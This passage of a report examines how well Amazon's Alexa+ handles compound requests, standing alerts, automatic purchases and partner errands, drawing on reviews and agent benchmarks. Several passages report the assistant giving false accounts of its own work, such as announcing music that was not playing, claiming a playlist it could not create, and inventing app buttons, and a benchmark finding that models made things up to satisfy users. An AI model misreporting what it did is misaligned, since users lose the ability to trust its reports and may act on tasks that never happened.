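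Moonraker presumably covers many combinations of tasks besides a ride and a text message, which would help explain its high cost. The model would have to plan each combination, check the result of each action and decide what to do next. That takes more calls to the model, or longer ones. The engineers who made Alexa+ faster got their biggest speedup by calling the model less often, so Moonraker would undo some of that improvement. Using Sonnet would also work against Amazon's effort to cut costs by replacing Anthropic's models with its own.

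The cost looks smaller per user. When Amazon (2026) announced new Echo devices in October 2026, it said that hundreds of millions of customers were using "the new Alexa experiences". Spread over 200 million people, $100 million is 50 cents each. But most of them probably get Alexa+ through Prime at no extra charge, so Amazon would have to recover the cost of Moonraker indirectly, for example if it led people to shop more or keep their memberships.

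Amazon also said in October that customers were asking Alexa to do "more complex things", but it did not say how often Alexa succeeded. By early December, there was no sign that Amazon had released, cancelled or acknowledged Moonraker. On 22 November, the news items on Amazon's page *Introducing Alexa+, the next generation of Alexa* covered new speakers, tablets and Fire TV software, but no release of linked actions.

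### Whether the two accounts conflict

Amazon said in 2025 that Alexa+ could chain API calls, but by mid-2026 it was reportedly spending heavily to make Alexa do almost the same thing. Both can be true if Alexa+ chains calls within one expert but has trouble chaining them across experts. Amazon has not confirmed this inference.

Booking an Uber takes several calls, because Alexa+ looks up fares before it orders the car. One expert can probably handle these calls, since they all concern rides, but a text message probably needs a different expert. In the re:Invent talk that Kazuya transcribed, Luu Tran described routing as finding "which one" of the available experts, tools and agents can handle a request. If Alexa+ sends the whole request to the ride expert, that expert can't text a friend. The Sonos user's experience also fits this explanation, since the lights and the television worked together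 but the music had to be handled separately.

Any limit on crossing between experts can't be absolute. Alexa+ can read an email from a school and add the early dismissals to the family calendar, and routines can combine lights with music. Tran was also explaining how Alexa+ handles a request with one purpose, and there may be a step he didn't mention that splits a compound request into parts. The limit may matter most when a request involves an outside company, because Amazon then controls only its own side of the exchange.

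Another, simpler explanation is that Amazon described the lunch reservation before the product could do it. Amazon made the statement on the day of the unveiling, when customers didn't yet have access. Pogue found in summer 2026 that Alexa+ "can't actually send texts". If he was right, Amazon's example could not have worked for him, however well the model planned it.

### Whether Alexa+ can send a text

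Pogue was told that texting was coming soon, but Amazon already had instructions for it online in May 2026. According to Amazon's *Bluetooth Set Up for Text to Contacts with Alexa+*, customers open the communication settings in the Alexa app, enable texting for an Echo and pair their phone with it over Bluetooth. Android users then allow texting, while iPhone users accept two permission requests and let the Echo show message notifications.

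The need for pairing suggests that the phone sends the message and the Echo only passes it on. If so, texting would probably stop working when the phone left the house.

A gradual rollout seems more likely than an unpaired phone, because Amazon told Pogue to wait when it could have told him how to pair it. In the UK version of the same instructions, Amazon warns that "not all features and services will be available at once" and that new ones will reach compatible devices during Early Access. Amazon may also have published the US instructions before most customers had the feature.

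By early December 2026, Amazon did not seem to have announced a general launch of texting to contacts. Some customers may have it anyway, and can check by looking for "Texting" in the app's communication settings. Tate (2026), in *You'll soon be able to text Alexa to shop on Amazon*, reports on a separate feature, announced in November, that now lets some invited US customers shop by texting Alexa. It doesn't let Alexa text their friends.

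Email is a possible substitute for messages that aren't urgent, such as plans for next week's lunch, but it is a poor way to tell a friend that a car is five minutes away. According to Amazon's *Using Email to Contacts with Alexa+*, customers with a linked email account can name a contact and dictate a message, then review and confirm the draft before Alexa+ sends it. Without a linked account, Alexa+ can only send the draft to the customer's own inbox.

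The review step also means that a linked request would rarely be as quick as it sounds. Someone who asks for a ride and a message still has to choose a car and approve the fare, and may then have to approve the message's wording. They do avoid making a second request and repeating the arrival time.

### When only half of the request works

Small errors add up over the steps of a single task, and the same happens when a customer asks for two tasks. Suppose that Alexa+ books rides correctly 90% of the time and sends texts correctly 90% of the time. These figures are only for illustration. If the two are independent, both succeed in

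0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

or 81% of requests. With a third task at the same rate, the figure drops to about 73%. To get a pair right 90% of the time, Alexa+ would have to get each task right about 95% of the time.

The 81% figure assumes the two tasks are independent, but they may not be, since a noisy kitchen could make both fail. The share of requests that fully succeed would range from 80% if the two failures never happened together to 90% if they always did, so 81% is close to the worst case.

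The table shows what a well-designed assistant should do in each case.

| Ride | Text | Chance | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | 81% | Confirm both, with the arrival time it sent |
| Works | Fails | 9% | Keep the car, explain that the friend has not been told, and offer to resend the text |
| Fails | Would have worked | 9% | Hold the text and explain that there is no car |
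| Fails | Would have failed | 1% | Hold the text and explain that there is no car |

Of every hundred requests, 19 fail, and in 18 of those, one task fails while the other works or would have worked. An assistant that takes compound requests therefore needs to handle partial failure well. On its smart home help page, Amazon promises that Alexa "completes these actions for you" but doesn't explain what happens if it completes only some of them.

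If Alexa+ books a ride but fails to text a friend, it should keep the ride, because the customer still needs to get somewhere and Uber may charge a cancellation fee. It should say at once which part failed so the customer can text the friend from a phone. If the customer answers "try again", Alexa+ should resend only the text, because repeating the whole request could order a second car.

If the ride booking fails, Alexa+ has to stop before it sends the text. Otherwise, on the same figures, the friend would get a false message in about one request in eleven. A message is also harder to take back than most bookings, so Alexa+ should send it last, after the ride company has returned an order number. The driver might still cancel, and Alexa+ would then have to offer to send a correction.

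Some pairs of requests need more care because one may be useless without the other. If a customer asks for a table at seven and a ride to the restaurant, Alexa+ should check that both are available before it books either. It should probably then book the table first, since restaurants often let people cancel for free. If the ride falls through, it should ask the customer what to do, because they might be happy to drive.

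All of this depends on Alexa+ correctly detecting whether each action worked. It told Del Rey that Spotify was playing when it wasn't, and it said "Sure" to the reviewer whose fan never turned off. People soon notice when a fan keeps running or a song doesn't play. For lights, they can ask "Have you turned off all my lights?", an example from the same help page. But if Alexa+ wrongly records a car as booked, it could tell a friend to expect someone who is still waiting at home.

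## Acting on standing instructions and making suggestions

Amazon also calls Alexa+ "proactive", meaning that it can help without a new request. It can follow a standing instruction, such as to tell a customer when concert tickets go on sale. It can make an unrequested suggestion, such as to leave early because traffic is heavy. It can also complete a task without asking the customer again, even if the task costs money.

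| Example | Kind of help | Status at the US launch on 4 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder that Ticketmaster tickets are on sale | Standing instruction | Probably live |
| Alert when a product falls to a chosen price | Standing instruction | Live since 2025 |
| Routine created by voice | Standing instruction | Live since 2025 |
| Advice to leave early in heavy traffic | Suggestion | Unclear |
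| News that a gift the customer wanted is on sale | Suggestion | Unclear |
| Alert to unusual activity on a Ring camera | Suggestion, once the customer turns it on | Apparently live |
| Automatic purchase at a chosen price | Task completed without asking again | Live since 2025 |
| Scheduled Actions, which can fill a shopping cart | Standing instruction | Added in May 2026 |
| Update Me When, which watches for new releases | Standing instruction | Added by September 2026 |

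Some of these fit more than one group. An automatic purchase also begins with an instruction, but it involves spending money. With Ring, the customer asks for alerts in general, and the software determines what counts as unusual.

Price alerts reached Alexa+ users from June 2025, and automatic buying was also available by voice before the launch, according to The Verge Today's *Amazon alexa plus shopping features automatic purchase*. Fortune (2023) had already reported that Alexa would announce deals on Prime Day shoppers' wish-list items up to 24 hours ahead, and that shoppers could authorise it to buy them.

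The Tech Outlook's *Alexa+ now available for everyone in the US* confirms that the Ring alerts were part of the launch publicity. Ring (2026) had listed them three weeks earlier among the features of its AI Pro subscription. Ticket reminders are harder to date because they appear in Amazon's list of things to try, which it updates periodically. The list promises a notification when tickets become available or fall to a price range the customer chooses. Amazon gives no start date for the traffic advice.

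### Has anyone fed Daisy?

In the re:Invent talk that Kazuya transcribed, Sai Rupanagudi described a standing instruction he uses at home. Someone drops by to feed his family's golden retriever, Daisy, while the family is at work, and a Ring camera covers the area around her bowl. He asked Alexa+ to tell him if Daisy had not had her food by noon on any day.

After routing the request, Alexa+ has to turn that sentence into a check that runs every day without him. The table shows what it has to decide and how each decision could go wrong. The failures are hypothetical.

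| Part of the request | What Alexa+ has to settle | A false alarm | A missed alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The camera | Which one overlooks the bowl | The visitor moves the bowl out of view | Alexa+ watches the hall and counts the visitor's arrival as a feeding |
| The dog | That "Daisy" is a cream golden retriever | Alexa+ doesn't recognise her in poor light | Another dog eats her food |
| The feeding | What it looks like on video | The visitor feeds her in the garden | Daisy licks an empty bowl |
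| The daily check | When the period starts and ends | Daisy eats at 11:59 and the video arrives late | The check runs on the first day only |
| The notification | Whom to tell, and where | A second message arrives after he has dealt with the first | An Echo makes the announcement in an empty house |

The meaning of "fed" is probably the hardest part. Rupanagudi used three versions of the condition: that someone has fed Daisy, that she has eaten, and that the visitor has come by noon. If the family gives Daisy breakfast at seven, she has eaten before noon whether or not the visitor comes. Alexa+ could then follow the instruction exactly and send nothing when the visitor doesn't come, even though Rupanagudi would want to know.

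If the camera's battery is flat, Alexa+ can't tell whether the dog has been fed. Treating the missing footage as a missed feeding could cause a false alarm, while ignoring it could leave a hungry dog unnoticed. The best response would be to tell the user that it couldn't check.

False alarms can outnumber correct alerts even when the system is fairly accurate, because missed feedings are rare. Suppose the visitor forgets on 5 of 250 working days. If Alexa+ fails to detect 4% of the feedings that take place, it sends about 10 false alarms a year (245 × 0.04 = 9.8). If it catches 90% of the missed feedings, it sends 4.5 correct alerts. About two alerts in three would be wrong, and after a few needless phone calls to the visitor, the owner might stop taking them seriously.

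Rupanagudi said he gets a notification on any day the visitor doesn't come. He didn't say how many alerts or mistakes there had been, so his account shows that Amazon could make the request work in one employee's home but gives little evidence about other homes.

It is also unclear whether ordinary customers can set up the same alert. They can ask about past events, as Gerut reports Panos Panay did when he came home at 10 p.m., asked who had fed the dog, and learned that nobody had. Amazon's *Use Ring AI Features with Alexa+* covers only spoken descriptions of people at the door and searches of recorded video, both of which require Ring AI Pro. Amazon's *Use Camera Event Summaries with Alexa+* covers simpler daily summaries of people, packages, motion and the doorbell. Neither page describes an alert for something that hasn't happened.

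Ring's alerts for unusual events wouldn't fill the gap. The feature learns what is normal for each camera from written descriptions of its video, and a visitor who doesn't come won't be in the video. Ring's example of an unusual event is a pack of coyotes appearing in the yard.

Earlier Alexa alerts for inactivity had conditions that were much easier to detect. Care Hub, a feature of the old Alexa for checking on a relative, could send an alert if a device detected no activity before a set time of day, according to Amazon. Any activity counted, so the software didn't have to identify what the activity was. Amazon's *How Do Alexa Occupancy Routines Work?* explains that Alexa can also turn off the lights after about seven minutes without signs of a person. According to Phelan's *Amazon’s consumer boss reveals how he plans for Alexa and cameras*, Panay has more ambitious uses in mind, including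 cameras that detect when the bins still need to go out.

### Buying when the price falls

Tracking a price is much easier than watching for a dog, because Amazon has the exact price in its own systems. Amazon's automatic purchasing feature, Auto Buy, is part of Alexa for Shopping, the assistant in its shopping app and website. Amazon called that assistant Rufus until 13 May 2026.

The customer sets the limit as a price or a discount, such as 30% off. When reporters for Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing* tried the feature in Rufus, the assistant asked them to confirm the price details and tick a box labelled "Auto Buy". According to ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon Rufus price alerts*, Rufus then checks the price every 30 minutes. It could therefore miss a deal that lasts only 20 minutes.

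Once the price reaches the limit, the assistant places the order with the customer's default card and delivery address. It then sends a notification, and Amazon allows free cancellation for 24 hours. If the price never reaches the limit, the request expires after six months, and the customer can cancel it sooner. A post on the bargain-hunting forum Slickdeals lists "Cancel my Auto Buy request" as a command for doing so. Volvoikar (2026) notes in *Alexa for Shopping can now auto-buy items when prices drop* that Auto Buy requires Prime and works only for products that ship from Amazon's own warehouses.

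A customer approves an Uber fare moments before the car sets off, but Auto Buy can charge them up to six months after they approve a purchase. The price limit prevents overpaying, but it doesn't help someone who has since bought the headphones elsewhere or moved house. The notification is the only protection against these mistakes, and a customer who ignores it for a day will probably have to return the parcel.

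Consent is less clear when someone sets up the purchase by speaking to an Echo, since there may be no box to tick. Amazon's optional spoken code for voice purchases should apply, because Amazon handles the payment itself.

Amazon says customers save 20% on average per purchase. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because customers choose the discount they wait for and the average excludes requests that expired before the price fell far enough.

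Before Prime Day in June 2026, Amazon described two kinds of alert for customers who only want to hear about a bargain. A price alert tracks one product, while a deal alert tracks a type of product, such as noise-cancelling headphones. Deal alerts arrive only once a day, which may be too late for a brief sale.

Amazon also advertises that Alexa for Shopping can automate "routine purchases", but it mostly just adds items to a cart. Customers can use Scheduled Actions to have pet food added every month, or to add a sunscreen if it drops to $10 and they haven't bought it in the last two months. According to Amazon, they then review the cart and check out themselves. Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026) makes the same distinction between these actions and Auto Buy. Volvoikar prefers the extra step to Subscribe & Save, Amazon's older service for repeat deliveries,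 which ships products whether or not the household has run out.

Panay expects Alexa to go further. He told Fortune's conference in December 2025 that if a customer orders groceries often enough, Alexa "can just order ahead of time for you". Such orders would need neither the explicit instruction nor the price limit. In late October 2026, customers still had to complete the checkout for Scheduled Actions themselves.

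The newest addition, Update Me When, sends alerts without making purchases. It searches the wider web as well as Amazon's catalogue for events such as a new book or a concert tour, according to Digital Commerce 360. Such events are less exact conditions than a price, so a fan who asks to hear about a tour may get an alert about a rumour.

### What testers have tried

The clearest independent test of a standing instruction comes from Consumer Reports in late 2025. Its reviewer asked Alexa+ to turn on his backyard lights if his floodlight camera detected motion in the middle of the night. Alexa+ created a Routine that does this between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m.

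Alexa+ had to choose the hours itself and chose reasonably, though a household that lets the dog out at 10:30 might prefer a later start. The test shows that Alexa+ can turn a spoken request into the right settings. The reviewer doesn't report how reliably the lights came on afterwards, or how often animals set them off.

Other users had trouble getting Routines to run. The bathroom-fan Routine in the review that M.G. Siegler quoted never ran, although Alexa+ had said it needed to create one. TP-Link's *What to Do If My Tapo Doorbell/Camera’s Detection Fails to Activate Alexa* describes a fault in which the camera detects and records a person but the Alexa Routine doesn't start. TP-Link blames an anomaly on Alexa's side and passes on a workaround from the Alexa team. In the forum thread *New Alexa Routines not triggering*, a Wyze user reported that old Routines still worked but new ones did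 not respond to the camera, which the user relied on as a burglar alarm at night. Neither account establishes that the household had Alexa+, so the faults may belong to the older Routine system. They still matter, because a Routine that someone creates by talking to Alexa+ also depends on a signal from the camera.

Routines also don't seem to cover errands. Amazon's *About Routines by Voice with Alexa+* gives examples such as controlling devices, playing music and making announcements, but doesn't mention rides or purchases. The list isn't exhaustive, but there is no good evidence that a customer can have Alexa+ book a ride whenever a flight lands.

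There seems to be no published independent test of the ticket reminders, the traffic advice, the unprompted news about gifts, the Ring alerts or the Daisy alert as Alexa+ features. Consumer Reports' reviewer couldn't try Alexa+'s video search because his Ring plan didn't include it. Modern Retail checked how a customer approves an automatic purchase, but nobody seems to have measured how reliably Auto Buy completes one. A reviewer can order an Uber in a minute, but a fair test of these features would mean waiting weeks for a price to fall or a tour to go on sale, and using a second source to know when it happened.

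### Why a missed alert goes unnoticed

Someone who orders a car is waiting for it, so they soon find out if it doesn't come. People don't wait for an alert in the same way, so a failure is harder to notice. If Rupanagudi hears nothing by noon, he can't tell from his office whether Daisy has eaten or the alert has failed.

Silence also takes a long time to become suspicious. Suppose again that the visitor forgets on 2% of working days, and that the alarm is perfect. It would stay silent for 30 working days in a row with a probability of

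0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55

A broken alarm would also be silent for all 30 days. So six weeks of silence is only about twice as likely from a broken alarm as from a perfect one, which would give Rupanagudi little reason to investigate.

Customers can check some of this themselves. Amazon says those who use Alexa+ Greetings, which lets Alexa+ talk to visitors at a Ring doorbell, can ask "What are my greetings instructions?" The answer confirms that Alexa+ has stored the instruction, but not that it will follow it. To test a camera Routine, customers can walk past the camera. If Auto Buy never places an order, they can check the product's price history, which now covers a full year, to see whether the price reached their limit.

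A daily message that Daisy ate at 11:20 would work better than an alert sent only when something is wrong, because a missing message would itself be a warning. But it would add a notification every day, which people hope to avoid when they ask to hear only about problems.

Unrequested suggestions are the hardest to check. A driver who gets stuck in traffic without a warning can't tell whether Alexa+ underestimated the delay, had no record of the trip or didn't check traffic at all.

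## How often Alexa+ gets tasks right

Amazon does not seem to have published how often partner tasks, such as rides, reservations and repairs, end with what the customer asked for. The closest figure is the 30% to 60% success rate Amazon gave for browser agents in March 2025. In May 2025, when a little over 100,000 people had Alexa+, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, cited the same range for most multi-step agents, according to Outlook Business' *Amazon’s Alexa+ Rolled Out to 100,000 Users, CEO Andy Jassy Reveals*. That range was an estimate for the whole industry and is now more than a year and a half old.

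Amazon could probably estimate a rough success rate from the order numbers its partners return, but a car that went to the wrong address would have an order number too.

The only public information comes from a handful of reviews and Amazon's figures on how much people use Alexa+. In the largest trial, which David Pogue ran in summer 2026, Alexa+ got about half of 135 tasks right.

### What the usage figures measure

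Amazon says in its launch post that customers interact with Alexa+ "more than twice as much" as they did with the old Alexa. Jassy wrote in a shareholder letter quoted by The Next Web that people also order three times as often. In March, Modern Retail (2026) reported the same tripling for completed purchases. In a June podcast, Automated's *Daniel Rausch on How Alexa Was Rebuilt for the AI Era* (2026), the Alexa vice president said households that already had many smart devices use them 50% more after a month with Alexa+. He said customers also spend 25% more time streaming music.

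These figures measure activity, including failed conversations. Failures can even raise the figures, because people try again. Pogue had to answer the same question four times when he ordered Thai food.

Orders are better evidence, since a completed purchase is at least a finished task. But a rise in orders doesn't show how many attempts failed. Suppose customers tried to buy something 100 times with the old Alexa and succeeded 80 times. If they try 400 times with Alexa+ and succeed 240 times, orders triple but the completion rate falls from 80% to 60%. The published figures also don't separate rides and takeaway meals from purchases in Amazon's own shop, which need no partner.

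The podcast's host, Brian Heater, suggested that the smart-home figure might be biased towards early adopters. Rausch replied that Amazon compares each household with its own earlier use. This accounts for enthusiasts having always used Alexa more, but the average may still leave out people who gave up on Alexa+ and went back to the old version.

Rausch also said that "stickiness", whether customers stay with a feature, is the best measure of success for something like Alexa's personality styles. More than 90% of customers keep the style they pick. Stickiness makes sense as a measure for a tone of voice, where only the customer's taste matters, but it would work badly for errands because someone can use Alexa+ every day for timers long after giving up on it for rides.

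### Pogue's 135 tasks

Pogue used a new 11-inch Echo Show that Amazon had lent him. He connected thermostats, doorbell cameras, speakers and a television, as well as his email, Uber and Grubhub accounts, and he filmed the session. He took many of the tasks from Amazon's list of things to try, so he was often checking whether an advertised feature worked.

Calendar commands went best. Alexa+ could tell him what he had on Monday or move a board meeting from Tuesday to Friday at 3 p.m., and he called this part "rock-solid". It was also good at factual questions. When he needed to be in New York by 11:30, it found a train from Bridgeport that arrived at 11:21. These requests may have worked because each has an exact answer in a single system.

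Alexa+ did badly with music, which the old Alexa handled well. Pogue asked for Dave Brubeck's "Take Five" and got Wes Montgomery. He complained and got Gerry Mulligan. Alexa+ kept announcing the right song while it played the wrong one. On the third try he got 23 seconds of silence, after which Alexa+ told him that the song should be playing. It took him hours to find that Alexa+ had registered his Spotify account as a free one, which can't play individual songs on request. The music worked after he removed the account and added it again. A better language model might not have corrected the account record, but it could have told him about the problem.

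Alexa+ did much the same when Pogue asked for a playlist of Broadway opening numbers. It said it had created "a fresh playlist", then played the finale of *Company*. It could not have made the playlist, because Pogue was using Spotify and Alexa+ can build playlists only in Amazon Music.

Alexa+ did little better at shopping on Amazon, where no outside company is involved. It quoted $639 for a laptop while the screen showed $696. When Pogue wanted a present for a son turning 21 who liked video games and soccer, it displayed gifts for women. It also had trouble with video, for example when he searched for help with a bicycle valve, and it told him he needed a Ring subscription he already had.

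Several items on Amazon's list did not work at all. He tried four times, on different days, to have Alexa+ create a podcast episode, and never got one. Asked for a personalised birthday song, a request that should have gone to Suno, Alexa+ replied that creating a song "is not supported". Reviewers had run into such mismatches before. Del Rey wrote in Fortune that during Early Access an on-screen prompt offered to help him choose a new lunch spot, but when he first asked for this, Alexa+ said it couldn't do it.

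Alexa+ was also unreliable when asked about its own features. When Pogue asked how to see a history of his commands, it directed him to buttons that don't exist in the Alexa app. Rausch said one of the team's early principles was "no dead ends," meaning that if Alexa+ can't do something, it should at least explain how to get it done. He said this requires Alexa+ to be an expert on itself. The principle may contribute to such errors if it leads Alexa+ to make up an answer when it should say it doesn't have one.

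### The Thai meal

The food order was one of the few tasks that depended on a partner. Pogue chose Grubhub over Uber Eats, but Alexa+ kept asking which one to use. After his third answer, it said it would use Grubhub, then listed both services again in the same reply. Pogue doesn't report whether the food came.

Alexa+ named the service he wanted, so it had clearly recognized his request, but it seems not to have applied his choice in the next step. Customers who link only one delivery account might avoid the problem, although nobody seems to have tested this.

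Amazon's announcement had promised a much smoother experience, comparing ordering with talking to a waiter, with "minimal back-and-forth". Customers can change their minds as they go, and before they pay, the screen shows every item, its price and the total. That summary should help them catch a wrong dish, but it couldn't have helped Pogue, whose loop began before he had chosen any food.

### Amazon's reply

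Pogue sent Amazon a list of the problems. With his permission, its engineers reviewed his whole history with Alexa+ to find the causes. The company replied that customers were giving increasingly positive feedback and that his account "does not reflect the experience most customers are having". It also said it had begun fixing several of the bugs and was investigating others.

Amazon didn't give a completion rate, which would have been the obvious way to support the first claim. By promising fixes, Amazon conceded that at least some of the failures were its own fault and not Pogue's. The promised fixes also mean that his result may already be out of date.

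### What "about half" is worth

If Pogue's tasks were a random sample, chance alone would leave a margin of error of about eight percentage points. For a result of 50% on 135 tasks, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 135) ≈ 0.084

which gives a range from about 42% to 58%. The calculation assumes that each task succeeds or fails independently, and Pogue's did not. The faulty Spotify record probably spoiled several music requests. If the tasks came in groups of five that tended to fail together, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, the margin would grow to about 12.5 points.

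How Pogue chose the tasks matters more than chance. Suppose that Alexa+ gets 90% of everyday commands right, such as timers and lights, but only 40% of less familiar requests. These figures are invented, but they show how much the mix can change the result:

| Who is asking | Everyday commands | Less familiar requests | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reviewer exploring the features | 20% | 80% | 50% |
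| A household with settled habits | 80% | 20% | 80% |

Pogue could be right about his test and Amazon right that most customers have a better time, even though reviewers and households use the same assistant. But Amazon's defence works only if everyday commands are reliable, and Pogue had trouble with songs and couldn't change the temperature on his thermostats.

The score also depends on one home's accounts and devices, and on how Pogue marked the answers. He didn't publish an exact count or a full list of results. "Take Five" failed several times and worked only after hours of repairs, so another reviewer might have marked it as a success or a failure.

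The biggest limitation for judging errands is that few of the tasks used partners. Apart from Spotify, Pogue describes four that did: the Uber ride, the Thai meal, the plumber and the birthday song. Only the ride clearly worked. Four tasks are far too few to estimate a completion rate for partner tasks, and "about half" is not such an estimate.

### Other reviews since the launch

Reece Rogers of WIRED used Alexa+ on an Echo Show 15 in his kitchen for more than a month and published his verdict in March 2026. 9to5Mac's *If Alexa+ is this bad, maybe we shouldn’t be too impatient* quotes him as saying that it "simply doesn't work well" and describing it as "half-completing tasks". At least once in every interaction, he finished something himself with the remote or the touchscreen. He also gave several examples of requests that failed until he found the right wording, a problem Alexa+ was supposed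 to eliminate.

Rogers's month with Alexa+ is better evidence of daily use than a single session, but he was judging the product as a whole, and the passages 9to5Mac quotes don't include a count of successful tasks. 9to5Mac was also arguing that Apple's customers shouldn't envy Amazon's, so it had reason to pick his harshest lines.

In a more recent trial in Germany, where Alexa+ was still in Early Access, Martin Thalberg gave up after a week. He has used Alexa for years and has a house full of Echos. In mobiFlip's *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* (2026), published on 5 November, he writes that even switching on a light felt slow. Alexa+ mixed up rooms and devices, and once, when he named a lamp and a brightness, it tried to turn up the heating. He preferred it when the old Alexa just said it didn't know how to help.

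This seems to be the only published trial from autumn 2026. It is an opinion piece about one household, it includes no partner tasks, and the German version may have faults that the American one doesn't. Still, it suggests that some people were having trouble with everyday commands nine months after the US launch.

### Reviews from Early Access

Consumer Reports' reviewer also used an Echo Show 15, in late 2025, and reached almost the opposite conclusion from Rogers. Consumer Reports called Alexa+ a "mostly good" chatbot and agent with some glitches. Alexa+ booked his Italian dinner through OpenTable and added an event to his Google calendar for the first and third Tuesdays of every month. It also handled loose wording, turning on the fan when he said the bathroom was damp. The reviewer had been moving his smart home away from Alexa but put those plans on hold.

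He had problems too, but less often. Besides the failed Uber order, Alexa+ gave the wrong day for a snowstorm. Rogers and the Consumer Reports reviewer used the same model of Echo, so the screen can't explain the difference. It may come from their requests, their homes, their patience or the months between the two tests.

A New York Times review from August 2025, reprinted in The Star as *Alexa got an AI brain transplant. How smart is it now?* (2025), was less favorable. It praised Alexa+ for booking a restaurant table. Alexa+ also set three kitchen timers from one request and emailed the reviewer an itinerary for San Diego. But it ignored his request to cancel an alarm, something the old Alexa had done for him hundreds of times, and couldn't find a research paper he had emailed to it.

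The most instructive failure came when the reviewer asked Alexa+ to look up the box grater recommended by Wirecutter, a product-review site, and put it in his Amazon cart. Alexa+ named an OXO grater as Wirecutter's choice, but the site recommends a Cuisipro. He happened to notice before ordering. Someone who didn't already know Wirecutter's choice would have bought the wrong grater and thought Alexa+ had done the task correctly.

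Like Thalberg, he went back to the old Alexa. Rausch told him that many of the flaws would soon be fixed.

Most of these mistakes do little harm. A more serious one was reported by The Next Web, where a beta tester said that Alexa had turned off the filter in a fish tank and killed their fish. This is a single second-hand report, without details of what the tester had asked for. A success rate would not reflect the difference in harm, because it would count this mistake the same as playing the wrong song.

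### Results by task

The table collects the published results, including those for rides and repairs from earlier in the report.

| Task | Date | Tester | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber ride | July 2025 to summer 2026 | Del Rey, Consumer Reports, Pogue | Two of three ordered correctly |
| Home repair | July 2025 | Tuohy | Request sent, no appointment |
| Home repair | Summer 2026 | Pogue | No septic service, plumbing request unfinished |
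| Restaurant table | July 2025 | Tuohy | Booked for the wrong day |
| Restaurant table | July 2025 | Del Rey | Declined, restaurant not on OpenTable |
| Restaurant table | August 2025 | New York Times | Booked |
| Restaurant table | Late 2025 | Consumer Reports | Booked |
| Food delivery | Summer 2026 | Pogue | Stuck on the choice of service |
| Song through Suno | Summer 2026 | Pogue | Declined |
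| Calendar | Late 2025 | Consumer Reports | Worked |
| Calendar | Summer 2026 | Pogue | Worked |
| Music | July 2025 | Del Rey | Announced but did not play |
| Music | Summer 2026 | Pogue | Wrong songs until he reconnected Spotify |
| Timers | August 2025 | New York Times | Worked |
| Alarm | August 2025 | New York Times | Ignored request to cancel |
| Lights | Late 2025 | Consumer Reports | Worked, even with loose wording |
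| Lights | Autumn 2026 | mobiFlip | Slow, confused rooms and devices |

Restaurant bookings have the best record of any partner task apart from rides, with two clear successes in four attempts. One of the failures came from the choice of partner, not from Alexa+ misunderstanding the request. But all four attempts were during Early Access, and there seems to be no published test of a restaurant booking since the launch.

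The table is not a fair sample, because reviewers are more likely to write about a strange failure than about a routine success, such as a timer that went off on time.

### Once or every time

Pogue seems to have tried most tasks only once or twice, but a household that orders a car every Friday needs the order to work every week. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed measuring this reliability with pass^k, the probability that an assistant completes a task in all of *k* separate attempts.

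A steady assistant that always completes the same half of its tasks is much more useful than an erratic one with a 50% chance at every task, because its owner can learn what to ask for. If a reviewer tries each task once, both assistants score about 50%. If the reviewer tries each task three times, the steady assistant still completes half of the tasks every time, while the erratic one completes only about 12.5% (0.5³) of them all three times.

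Alexa+ has shown signs of failing some requests consistently and handling others inconsistently. Pogue's podcast request failed on all four attempts, while the bathroom fan in the review that Siegler quotes behaved differently from one attempt to the next. We can't tell from Pogue's overall score which pattern is more common.

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing AI systems, can show how consistently a system completes the same task. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested AI models on 507 tasks from business workflows, running each task 20 times. GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, succeeded in 46% of single attempts, close to Pogue's figure for Alexa+. It completed 44 tasks all 20 times, failed 77 every time, and had mixed results on the other 386, about three-quarters of the total.

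Newer models differ widely in consistency. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58% of single attempts and completed an estimated 47% of tasks in all 20 attempts, so it was mostly consistent. Kimi-K3 completed 94% of the tasks at least once but only an estimated 18% every time. With enough takes, someone could record a flawless demo of Kimi-K3 doing nearly any of these tasks, but few people would want to rely on it.

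*CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, 2026) describes a test of car assistants that is closer to what Alexa+ does. A language model plays the user. The test has 58 tools and 254 public tasks, and an assistant gets credit for a task only if it passes three separate trials, according to *Policy as Code* (2026). In some tasks, the assistant lacks a tool or information it needs and should admit that it can't help. Other tasks are ambiguous, and the assistant has to ask a question or look something up before it acts. In the first results, even leading models passed fewer than half of the ambiguous tasks consistently, because they acted too soon. They also often made things up to satisfy the user, much as Alexa+ did with the Broadway playlist.

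By August 2026, Wu, Zhang and colleagues had raised GPT-5.5's rate of passing all three trials from 59.9% to 94.5% by giving it a bank of skills that improves with experience (*TRACE*, 2026). They built the skill bank for a CAR-bench competition, so the gain might be smaller elsewhere. Still, the result suggests that Amazon could make Alexa+ much more dependable without waiting for a better language model.

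Tasks are harder to complete by voice than in text. In *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, March 2026), GPT-5 completed 85% of a set of customer-service tasks in text, while voice agents completed 31% to 51% with clean audio and 26% to 38% with background noise and varied accents. *DuplexWorld* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) later tested five commercial voice systems on tasks such as banking and travel. The best system completed 49% of tasks in a single attempt. When it tried each task three times, it succeeded every time on roughly half as many.

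One of the five was Amazon's speech model Nova 2 Sonic, which completed about 1%. This is a poor guide to Alexa+, which combines many models and has its own software for carrying out tasks. The test is more useful for showing that a voice assistant can handle conversation well and still get almost nothing done, since Nova 2 Sonic was respectable at taking turns and the best of the five at ignoring distractions.

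### A test that would settle the matter

A proper test of Alexa+ would begin with a list of perhaps 40 tasks, published before anyone tried them. About half could be everyday commands and the rest errands through partners. Some should be impossible, such as booking a table at a restaurant that isn't on OpenTable, to check whether Alexa+ tells the user it can't do them. The organisers should give people a goal rather than a script, because Rogers had trouble finding the right words.

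In some trials, the right response would be to do nothing. *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (2026), a survey of such tests, describes a benchmark in which people talk to themselves or to each other and the assistant has to work out when to stay silent. Alexa+ would fail a test like this if it cancelled a dinner reservation because two people near an Echo were discussing whether to cancel it.

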